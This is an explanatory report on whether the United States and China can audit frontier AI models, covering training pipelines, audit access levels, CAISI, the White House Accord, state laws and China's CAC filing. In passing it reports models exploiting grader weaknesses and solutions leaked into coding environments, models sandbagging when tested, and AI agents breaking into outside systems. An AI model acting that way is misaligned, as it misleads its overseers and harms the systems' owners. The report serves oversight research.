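# Whether the United States and China can audit the AI systems their own firms build

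## What an audit of a frontier model has to establish

In an AI audit, someone other than the developer examines a model and the firm that built it, and checks both against stated claims or standards, using information the public does not have. Calls for such audits focus on frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the best performance of their time. The firms that train the most capable ones are in the United States and China, and both governments say that somebody should check what those firms build. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests models under agreements with their developers. In China, the Cyberspace Administration (CAC) runs a filing procedure in which public generative AI services go through assessment and registration before launch. Neither arrangement is necessarily a full audit. How close each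 state could come to one depends first on what there is to examine, which includes much more than the chatbot a user sees.

### The training pipeline

A finished model consists of weights, up to trillions of numbers set by training. The training pipeline consists of the steps, data, code and computing that produce them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes in some detail the pipeline for the largest language model from NVIDIA, the American chip maker. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does the same for V4-Pro, the larger of two related models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NVIDIA claims its model is about as accurate as other leading open models. DeepSeek says V4-Pro trails the best closed models in reasoning by three to six months.

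The work starts with data. NVIDIA sorts its collection into 19 categories. Web pages, some filtered for quality and some synthetic, make up about 49% of the text in the first phase of training, and the rest includes code, academic papers, legal material and text in 11 languages besides English. DeepSeek says it filters out mass-produced, templated web pages and favors long documents such as scientific papers.

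Pre-training, the first and largest stage, runs this text through the model. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Both models are "mixtures of experts", which means that each token passes through only a small part of the network, so the number of active parameters is far below the total. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For NVIDIA's model, that is 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The rule ignores some of the work and all later stages, so this estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

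| | Nemotron 3 Ultra (United States) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total | 550 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters active per token | 55 billion | 49 billion |
| Pre-training text | 20 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens |
| Pre-training operations (rule-of-thumb estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Specialist models merged into the final one | more than ten | more than ten |
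| Scale of practice by trial and error | 8,192 attempts per batch, 16 for each task | a platform running hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once |

NVIDIA worked with saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals of 25 billion tokens, or about 800 over the run. The base model that went on to the next stage was a weighted average of the checkpoints from a stretch of 500 billion tokens.

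Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples. NVIDIA's settings imply about 70 billion tokens of these examples, roughly a third of one percent of the pre-training text, and, by the same rule of thumb, about 2 × 10²² operations. An auditor who judged each stage by how much computing it used would barely notice this one, yet it includes the examples that teach the model to use tools and refuse harmful requests.

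The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on simulated tasks and a program scores each attempt. Each task, together with its scoring, is a training environment. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an environment of 2,847 competitive programming problems, each with an executable program that judges the answer. In software engineering environments, the model edits a code repository, and hidden tests determine whether it earns a reward. NVIDIA found that the repository's later history contained the correct solution, which the model could have copied for full reward, so its engineers deleted that history and blocked the commands that could download it again.

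Conversational answers can't be checked against hidden tests, so a model grades them. NVIDIA reports that its models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the grader as they grow more capable, and that a better grader reduces the problem without ending it. On tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek uses the model in training as its own grader and trains both abilities together with only a small set of human annotations. To explain why a finished model prefers one kind of answer, an auditor has to find out what the grader rewarded, which in DeepSeek's case means studying the same network.

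Both firms trained more than ten specialists (for mathematics, coding, search and so on) and merged them by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. In the version they use, the student model writes an answer, the specialist for that field calculates how likely it would have been to write each token, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's. NVIDIA trained its reasoning specialist on a 40-billion-token mixture that came largely from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A complete history of NVIDIA's model would therefore need records that only DeepSeek holds.

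Firms train some safeguards into a model's weights and add others around the model at release. In training, NVIDIA used about 135,000 safety examples in seven languages and a specialist model that learned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents. The safeguards added at release include filters on inputs and outputs, usage monitoring and limits on tools, and a firm can change these overnight without changing the weights. A release can also include several versions of a model. NVIDIA, for example, published the base model, the post-trained model and a compressed version.

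The training recipe also changes quickly, so an inspector who learned the pipeline in spring 2026 would have had to relearn much of it by autumn. In April, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) described reinforcement learning as a sequence of stages. By June, NVIDIA had rebuilt the process around specialists. DeepSeek had likewise replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that a base model with far fewer active parameters and a reworked data pipeline performed on a par with V4-Pro's base model.

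### Four questions an audit may answer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by nearly fifty researchers, gives the fullest definition of an audit in this field. It combines verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a stated figure for training compute. Evaluation measures the properties of a system, or of the organisation behind it, against a standard. Both require deep and secure access to non-public information, and both cover the whole company. The proposal sets this wide scope because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the risk. A firm may have a well-controlled public product and also an internal version with broader permissions. Two components that are each safe can also become unsafe when the firm connects them.

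Within that scope, an audit may try to find out what the model can do, how it tends to behave, how the firm made it, and why it behaves as it does. Some of these questions are much harder to answer than others.

Capability is the easiest to establish. The auditor sets tasks and scores the results, and one success is enough to prove that the model has the ability. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because results can depend on the settings used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 0.4% of the problems in Apex, a set of very hard mathematics questions, with extended reasoning switched off and 38.3% at the highest reasoning setting, using the same weights. An auditor who tested it only with extended reasoning off would have reported almost no ability to solve these problems.

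To establish a model's tendencies, an auditor has to measure how often it lies, refuses or oversteps its instructions, and must choose the test situations from an unlimited supply. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging.

An auditor needs the firm's records to establish how it made the model, and a state with legal power over the firm can demand them. The records also help the auditor interpret capability scores. In a smaller-scale trial, NVIDIA added synthetic exercises modelled on the training portions of public test sets, and the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9. NVIDIA kept the held-out test questions out of the process, but an auditor would still interpret the higher score differently after learning that the model had been trained on such exercises.

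NVIDIA's own training run shows that developers cannot always explain why a problem occurs. Around 8 trillion tokens in, the prediction error began to climb. The engineers traced this to a step in the output layer where they had lowered the numerical precision to gain speed, and rounding had erased part of the correction signal. They returned to an earlier checkpoint and restored the precision, and the run recovered. Around 16 trillion tokens the error climbed again, and this time higher precision did not help. The engineers compared internal measurements across the whole run and against a smaller sister model. They found two anomalies that accompanied the problem but could not determine its cause. They worked around it by going back to 15 trillion tokens and starting early to reduce the size of each adjustment, and they cut the planned run to 20 trillion. DeepSeek, which had instabilities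 of its own, found two techniques that worked but calls the theory behind them an open question.

These faults were numerical rather than behavioral, so they are only indirect evidence about whether anyone could explain why a model lied or refused a request. But the people who failed to find the cause had all the logs and checkpoints and the machines to rerun the experiment, and a government inspector would have had no more than that.

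A state can therefore be able to answer the first question but not the last. Brundage and colleagues note that CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, have found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. Finding problems this way requires good tests and an early copy of the model, but not an explanation of how billions of weights produced the fault. Without that explanation, nobody can be sure that a fix has removed the cause and not just the symptom the test detected.

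### Three kinds of access

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The auditor can, for example, ask the model for a program that breaks into a computer, then run it in a sealed environment to see whether it works. If the developer also lets the auditor switch off the outer filters, the tests can show what the model could do if those filters failed.

With white-box access, an auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal activity. NVIDIA's engineers used this access to see how evenly the network spread its work over its experts. In one layer, the busiest expert's load rose from about five times an even share to about twelve times by 12 trillion training tokens. This imbalance seemed to accompany the instability, and no transcript of answers would show it. An auditor with this access can also alter the model, for instance by training away its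 refusals to see how it responds without them.

Pipeline access covers training data, code, logs, documents and interviews with staff. It would let an outsider learn that a coding environment had contained the solutions to its own tasks, or that another company's model had written the reasoning examples. NVIDIA disclosed both. If it had not, an auditor with only the weights would have had to infer them from indirect signs.

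The three kinds of access do not always come in this order. NVIDIA and DeepSeek gave everybody white-box access, including each other's governments, by publishing their models' weights. NVIDIA also gave some pipeline access by releasing training recipes and a large part of its data, while DeepSeek only describes in two paragraphs how it built a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens. Brundage and colleagues confine their proposal mainly to closed-weight models, where the auditor needs the firm's cooperation or a legal order to see anything a customer can't.

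Firms have reason to limit auditors' access, because their weights and data are trade secrets that thieves or foreign governments would want. The proposal borrows safeguards from other industries, such as work on company premises, monitored laptops, and the "clean rooms" that firms use to inspect each other's books before a merger. Software can also help. Anthropic and the British institute have tested PySyft, a system that uses protected hardware to keep each side's material hidden from the other, but so far only with small models that were not in production.

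### The AI Assurance Levels

Giving auditors access requires money and trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for showing how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels are easiest to understand by what the auditor still has to take on trust. The costs are the proposal's loose estimates, given "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
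|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outputs of several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; selected documents | Most of what the company states about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Partial view of the internals; samples of logs and training data; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving |
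| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights of all models, training data, full computing records, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That no one has an evasion technique, or a way to break the cryptography, unknown to the designers |

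An AAL-1 audit might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That is useful, but it leaves open whether a more skilled tester would have elicited the ability, whether the firm follows its written policies, and whether it has another model it didn't disclose. At AAL-2, the auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. This catches negligence and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss a determined fraud. AAL-3 aims to catch most concealment, including large training runs that the firm has not declared. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that a rich and motivated firm will cheat wherever it can. This level has been proposed as one that the United States and China might one day need to verify cooperation on basic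 safety standards.

A January 2026 paper called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Most outside assessments at that time used only public information and public products. When developers granted more access, they did so under individually negotiated, mostly confidential contracts, and they had considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what the assessors could publish. Only some very recent assessments had reached AAL-1, and according to the paper even these would not qualify as audits in some other industries. The paper judged AAL-2 achievable by the middle of 2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and in common methods, and recommended it as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

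The proposal rates the two upper levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, as not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, though elsewhere it calls AAL-3 only "very difficult". It gives early and late 2027 as possible dates, provided serious investment starts soon. AAL-3's institutional requirements are that someone other than the audited firm pays the auditors, and that they may examine any system or decision. It also requires compute accounting, a complete and checkable ledger of what every chip was doing, which would expose any undeclared training run. The proposal describes this as technically challenging. AAL-3 further requires cryptographic evidence that the declared data and code produced the model's weights. For AAL-4, the auditors would also need grounds to trust the hardware, and the proposal goes as far as destructively testing sample chips for tampering.

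The scale mainly measures how well an audit guards against error and deception by the company, which limits its value for everything a state might want from it. A firm can be honest and open every log yet still be unable to explain what its model does, as NVIDIA was with its second failure. Brundage and colleagues partly allow for this. They list comprehensive research on model internals among the methods of AAL-3, and unknown weaknesses in the techniques for making models behave well among the uncertainties that remain at that level. But a high level indicates that the evidence is complete, and even complete evidence may not explain why a model behaves as it does.

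### Authority, access, resources and method

Four conditions therefore determine whether a state can answer a given question about a model, and all of them must hold. The state needs authority, meaning either a legal power to require the examination or an agreement that the firm will keep. It needs actual access to the outputs, the weights or the pipeline, depending on the question. It needs skilled people, money and enough computing power to run the tests. Finally, it needs a method for getting an answer from the evidence.

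A legislature can supply the first condition by statute, enforce the second with penalties, and fund the third, although trained staff may take years to appear. The fourth, method, is the only one that no state can secure by legislation, and this limits Washington, Beijing and the developers alike. A parliament can order a firm to hand over its weights, but an order to explain them achieves nothing if neither the firm nor the inspector knows how. Money helps indirectly by paying for research, and several of the tools that AAL-3 and AAL-4 lack look like engineering problems that a few years of funding might solve. But no budget can guarantee when a research result will arrive, or whether it will arrive at all.

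## Getting authority and access in the United States

No federal law requires developers to show the government a frontier model before releasing it. Federal officials see unreleased models because firms let them, and in 2026 the Trump administration added several voluntary arrangements for this access. Some states have passed binding rules, but these mostly require firms to publish information about themselves rather than let outsiders examine their models.

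### CAISI's agreements

CAISI has the longest-running arrangement. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a 2023 executive order under President Biden set up the body as the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic became its first partners in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships continue under updated memoranda of understanding, which usually record what the parties intend without creating a duty that a court would enforce.

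*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, describes how the access works. The developer supplies a model before releasing it to the public. CAISI evaluators, sometimes with colleagues from other agencies, test it for abilities relevant to national security and give feedback through a group of government specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI may also test models after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST doesn't break these down by firm or depth, and the count could include both a quick set of questions and a month of skilled probing.

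Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which keeps trained refusals from hiding what a model can do. If the refusals are trained into the weights, the firm has to prepare a separate version, and CAISI needs a way to confirm that it has the same abilities as the one customers will use.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators could draw on secret knowledge of weapons or hacking methods. It is hard to judge how much of this testing happens. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements between agencies do not yet exist in usable form. Running a model on a classified network requires a copy of its weights on the machines there, but holding that copy does not by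 itself give anyone permission to examine it.

NIST mentions no access to training data, training logs or weights, though the information-sharing it refers to could include some of these if a firm chose to offer them. The announcement therefore describes black-box access, which lets CAISI test what a model can do but not check how the firm made it. CAISI also cannot delay a release. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that disagrees with a finding may release the model anyway.

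The agreements announced by May 2026 cover five firms, which do not include Meta or NVIDIA. NVIDIA's absence matters less than it might, because CAISI can download the published weights of its Nemotron models.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that opened another route to unreleased models. Under one of its clauses, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an unofficial copy of the text. The order therefore rules out the oversight some officials had in mind before the signing, which they compared to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press.

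Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other departments develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. The NSA's director then decides which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which can come well before the public release. The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners.

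The order covers models based only on their cyber capability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside it. The order also does not name CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and they must consult several officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director. A firm can therefore deal with CAISI under its agreement and with the security agencies under the order, which does not specify how the two reviews fit together. The order provides for "access to covered frontier models" with protection for intellectual property, but does not specify whether access means more than sending inputs and reading outputs.

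The departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. In the blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, Goryachev (2026) reports that the White House went through the finished version with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The public has not seen it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, 28 organisations, from the progressive group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, called the process confidential and asked the president to release the framework. They feared that a government with first access could restrict everyone else's access, and that rules known only to the largest firms would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

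Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, since a firm that knew them could train its model on them. The letter instead calls for disclosure of the review's standards, requirements and structure, and accepts that the government may have to withhold some portions. Without this information, nobody outside the process can tell what a favourable result means.

### The White House Accord

Under the Accord of 29 September 2026, by contrast, the firms pledge to have themselves examined, and the government encourages them to do so. Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with the president. It is one page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The White House posted the text on social media, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump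 and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of it.

The signatories promise four layers of control. First, internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the firm fixes any problems. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditors and makes sure that the firm fixes the problems.

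The third layer is much narrower than a full audit because the Accord requires the outsider to verify that a firm's controls work, but not to evaluate whether they are sufficient. The outsider assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the firm decides what they are intended to do. If a company's rule is to scan a tenth of its agents' activity for signs of hacking, an auditor could meet the Accord's terms by confirming that the scanner covers a tenth and works properly, without asking whether a tenth is enough.

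An evaluation would need an agreed outside standard, and none exists yet. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The meetings also carry a legal risk, because competitors who agree on common rules can face antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued over the firms' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

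The four commitments also let the firms decide what auditors can see and what is published. They do not specify whether the auditor may see weights, training data or logs, so each company will settle this in its contract with the auditor. The reports go to the board committee, and the commitments do not require the firms to send the government a copy or release a public version.

Some firms take part in one arrangement and not in another:

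| Firm | CAISI agreement announced by May 2026 | Reported at the August meeting on the June framework | Signed the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, since 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes |

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and for two months it had no timetable. On 3 December 2026, members of his AI task force met the signatories (the White House listed SpaceX in xAI's place) and, according to Reuters, they settled on two deadlines. By 31 December, the companies are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have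 the board committee meet by then to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor, says the meeting "adds heft" to the Accord but calls it nonbinding.

The dates make failure visible, since anyone can ask in January which firms have hired an auditor. Oddly, though, firms must hire their auditors a month before they need the minimum standards that the auditors will presumably check. An auditor who starts on the last permitted day has 31 days before the board committee's target date. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the lowest assurance level takes from weeks to a few months, so board committees may have little outside evidence to consider in their first reviews.

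### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force at the December meeting is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October 2026. (His administration now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the defence department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which set a deadline 120 days later, in about mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects, one of which is "model control and accountability".

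The Force's role in oversight is still taking shape. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a working group on the Accord under Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Stan also reports that Michael will build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches and other failures. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. According to a White House account that Stan cites, the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later, Clayton went further in a television interview. MeriTalk reported that the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting and quoted him as saying that people "want to know the government is the cop on the beat".

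A duty to report incidents would give the government facts it now learns late or by accident, but only after something had gone wrong. None of the tasks the Force has announced involves examining a model. One of its leaders, Ferguson, does have compulsory powers because he also runs the FTC. The FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Baker Botts, another law firm, expects the investigation to compel executives to testify and firms to hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). This is the nearest thing to a federal power over a developer's records, but it is meant to establish whether a company broke the law, so it offers no routine way to inspect a model that nobody has complained about.

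### State laws

The states have written most of the rules that bind frontier developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it does not require an outside audit, and developers write the documents themselves and may black out trade secrets and security details before publication. The state also receives summaries of some risk assessments, but SB 53 gives it no right to test the model or inspect the training data.

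SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which leaves out some very capable ones. NVIDIA, which signed the Accord, pre-trained its largest language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with only about a fifteenth of that, by a rule-of-thumb estimate. Unless the later stages of training used many times more computing than pre-training did, the law does not cover the model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same model, in which developers publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that will issue its own annual reports on the firms, though these will still rely largely on what the firms disclose.

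Illinois has gone further by including safety audits in its rules, according to Crowell & Moring. Under SB 315, these start in 2028. OpenAI wants Congress to build on all three state laws, and its proposed federal framework shows what such an audit might involve. Each year, a large developer would hire an independent third party to check whether it had complied with its safety requirements, including its own framework, internal controls and governance. In a clause-by-clause review of the proposal, Khan objects that the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor, and suggests rotating auditors or having someone else select them. She also observes that such an audit tests whether a lab followed its own framework, not whether its public report is complete. She proposes that the firm file an unredacted version confidentially with a regulator, so that someone outside the firm can see what it removed.

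An audit duty also requires qualified auditors, and Khan finds that a pool of them for frontier AI does not meaningfully exist. Two California bills concern the auditors rather than the models. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 provided for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems. In October 2026, Crowell & Moring reported that California had just enacted laws that create a validation process for AI auditors. Such a process can keep out unqualified auditors, but it does not by itself give a validated auditor the right to enter a company. That right has to come from a contract or a separate law like the one in Illinois.

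### The FRONTIER Act

The proposed FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would turn much of this into federal law, with requirements that resemble the Accord's. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require robust internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. The examiners would therefore be private evaluators. How much they could see and publish would depend on the bill's final wording, which Congress was still considering in late October 2026. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

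A federal law could also weaken the states' rules. Pillsbury, a law firm, described a bipartisan discussion draft from June that would set up a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. OpenAI's proposal likewise asks Congress to override state laws on frontier safety once a federal framework is in place. Khan worries that this could leave a gap, because Congress can cancel a state law such as SB 53 on the day a federal act takes effect, but the federal tests meant to replace it may need years of work.

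### Private auditing or a federal power

President Trump's case for voluntary arrangements is mainly about speed. Newsday reported that he called off an earlier version of the June order because he did not want anything to interfere with the American lead over China and everyone else. He praises the Accord as "tremendous self-policing". Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that several layers of audits and reviews should give people more confidence that each lab's technology will work as intended. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, calls the June order's voluntary framework a workable starting point.

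Ferguson also warns that companies may use safety fears to lobby for regulation that works as a "moat" against smaller rivals. This concern has some merit, since a large firm can absorb the cost of an audit more easily than a new one. But voluntary schemes can also favour the firms that helped to shape them, and the 28 organisations that wrote to the president made nearly the same complaint about the confidential voluntary framework. The moat argument is therefore a reason to be careful about who writes the rules and who pays for compliance, but it does not settle whether the rules should be compulsory.

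But two of the firms that a compulsory power would bind have proposed versions of it. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to disclose the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Anthropic published its own framework days later. Khan likens it to the Federal Aviation Administration's regime because the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

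The difference between the two proposals matters most for the most serious risks. Disclosure and later liability can discipline a firm for an ordinary fault, but Khan argues that neither can undo a catastrophe. She also criticises OpenAI's deadline rule, under which the check would be weakest when CAISI was overloaded. A time-limited extension would avoid this problem.

Khan's more basic objection is that OpenAI's proposal relies on measurements that do not yet exist. CAISI would assess "loss of control" and "recursive self-improvement" (AI speeding up the development of AI), but neither has an accepted method of measurement. Khan says even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. The proposal never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability all use the term. She points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents,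 which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI says CAISI should develop the missing methods with the developers. Khan replies that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, so firms would shape the rules that bind them.

She suggests that Congress could have government staff do the assessments instead of leaving them to private auditors, since there are only about five frontier labs. This might be quicker than building a certified private industry, and the assessor would not be paid by the firm it assesses. Private evaluators, including the Accord's auditors, have no better way to measure loss of control than CAISI does, though the Accord's narrow wording mostly lets its auditors avoid the question.

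The objection is strongest against a power to block releases. An official who stops a product needs a threshold that the product has crossed, and a company will contest that threshold in court if no accepted method supports it. The objection applies much less to a power to inspect records, because an inspector can compare a firm's declared training compute with its logs, or look for test questions in its training data, without an agreed measure of loss of control. Congress could create that power now, without waiting for better measurement methods. It would give federal evaluators access to the training pipeline that neither CAISI's announced agreements nor the June order clearly provides.

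## Getting authority and access in China

A firm generally has to file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public in mainland China, under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. No US federal agency has a comparable power over the launch of a model. But filing deals mainly with what a service might show its users, and officials can complete it without learning much about the underlying model.

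### One service's path through filing

A company that has trained its own language model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China first has to work out whether the rules apply. They cover public services with "public-opinion attributes or social-mobilization capability", which roughly means services that could spread views or move people to act together. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies, lists coding assistants, image generators, AI search and customer-support tools among the products that may require filing. A company that only sells access through an API, a connection that lets other firms' software call the model, also counts as a provider.

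A company must file if it developed the model, fine-tuned it or runs its own copy. If its application only calls a model that has already completed filing, it needs a lighter registration with the CAC's local office instead. The company in this example trained its own model, so it must file.

The company then assesses itself against TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, and the organisations that drafted the document include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu, all of which develop AI models. The company may do the assessment in-house or hire a third party. For every provision, the assessor records "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. The provisions cover the training data, the model's answers and how the service is run, including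 complaint channels and a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. The assessor also checks samples of the training data and gives the model a set of test questions.

Both checks look for 31 listed risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The list does not include the ability to break into a computer or design a pathogen. Under another part of the standard, providers should be cautious about AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and should focus on the risk that people will use AI to write malware or create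 biological or chemical weapons. The standard sets no test or pass mark for any of these.

The company next writes a report with the result for each provision, the supporting evidence and an overall conclusion. If it did the assessment in-house, the firm's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the assessment's legal part must sign the report, which gives officials named individuals to hold to account. The standard does not require these signatures when a third party does the assessment, and it sets no qualifications for the third party.

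The company submits the filing through the CAC's local office, and the national CAC completes it with other departments. Officials also test the model themselves. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said in a July 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *China's Mythos Moment*, that developers submit their test results and give the CAC API access and accounts for testing. This official testing is the part of filing closest to an audit, because someone other than the developer does it. Its depth is hard to judge from outside, since Sheehan's description would fit either an afternoon of politically sensitive questions or several weeks of skilled probing.

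The grounds for refusal are also unclear. TC260 wrote the standard partly as a reference for officials judging a service's safety, but the standard doesn't list faults that must lead to rejection. A company can even report that it fails some provisions, provided it explains why and describes how it will meet them. It then concludes that it "partially" meets the requirements, and officials decide how to respond. One requirement leaves little room for argument, which is that a company building on someone else's foundation model must choose one that has completed filing. An American model with no Chinese filing therefore can't power a public Chinese chatbot, however safe it is.

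These details come from the 2024 document, and some of the numbers may have changed since. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) reproduces a draft national standard that followed three months later. The draft kept the same 31 risks, and so the same emphasis on content.

A service that passes gets a filing number, which it must display prominently with the model's name. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November, gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by the end of October. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) has the figures for March and April. Yicai, a business news outlet, reported those for May to August in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*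 (2026).

| Period in 2026 | New services filed | New applications registered | Total filed at end of period | Total registered at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | 72 | 49 | 868 (by subtraction) | 530 (by subtraction) |
| May–June | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

In these eight months the CAC completed 449 filings, more than a third of the total since the procedure began. In September and October it completed just over two a day, weekends included. An audit at the lowest level of Brundage and colleagues' scale takes weeks to a few months, so the CAC is very unlikely to be giving each service a similar review. It could still review the few most capable models more deeply. In its November notice, the CAC singles out three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction,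 but the notice has no category for frontier models.

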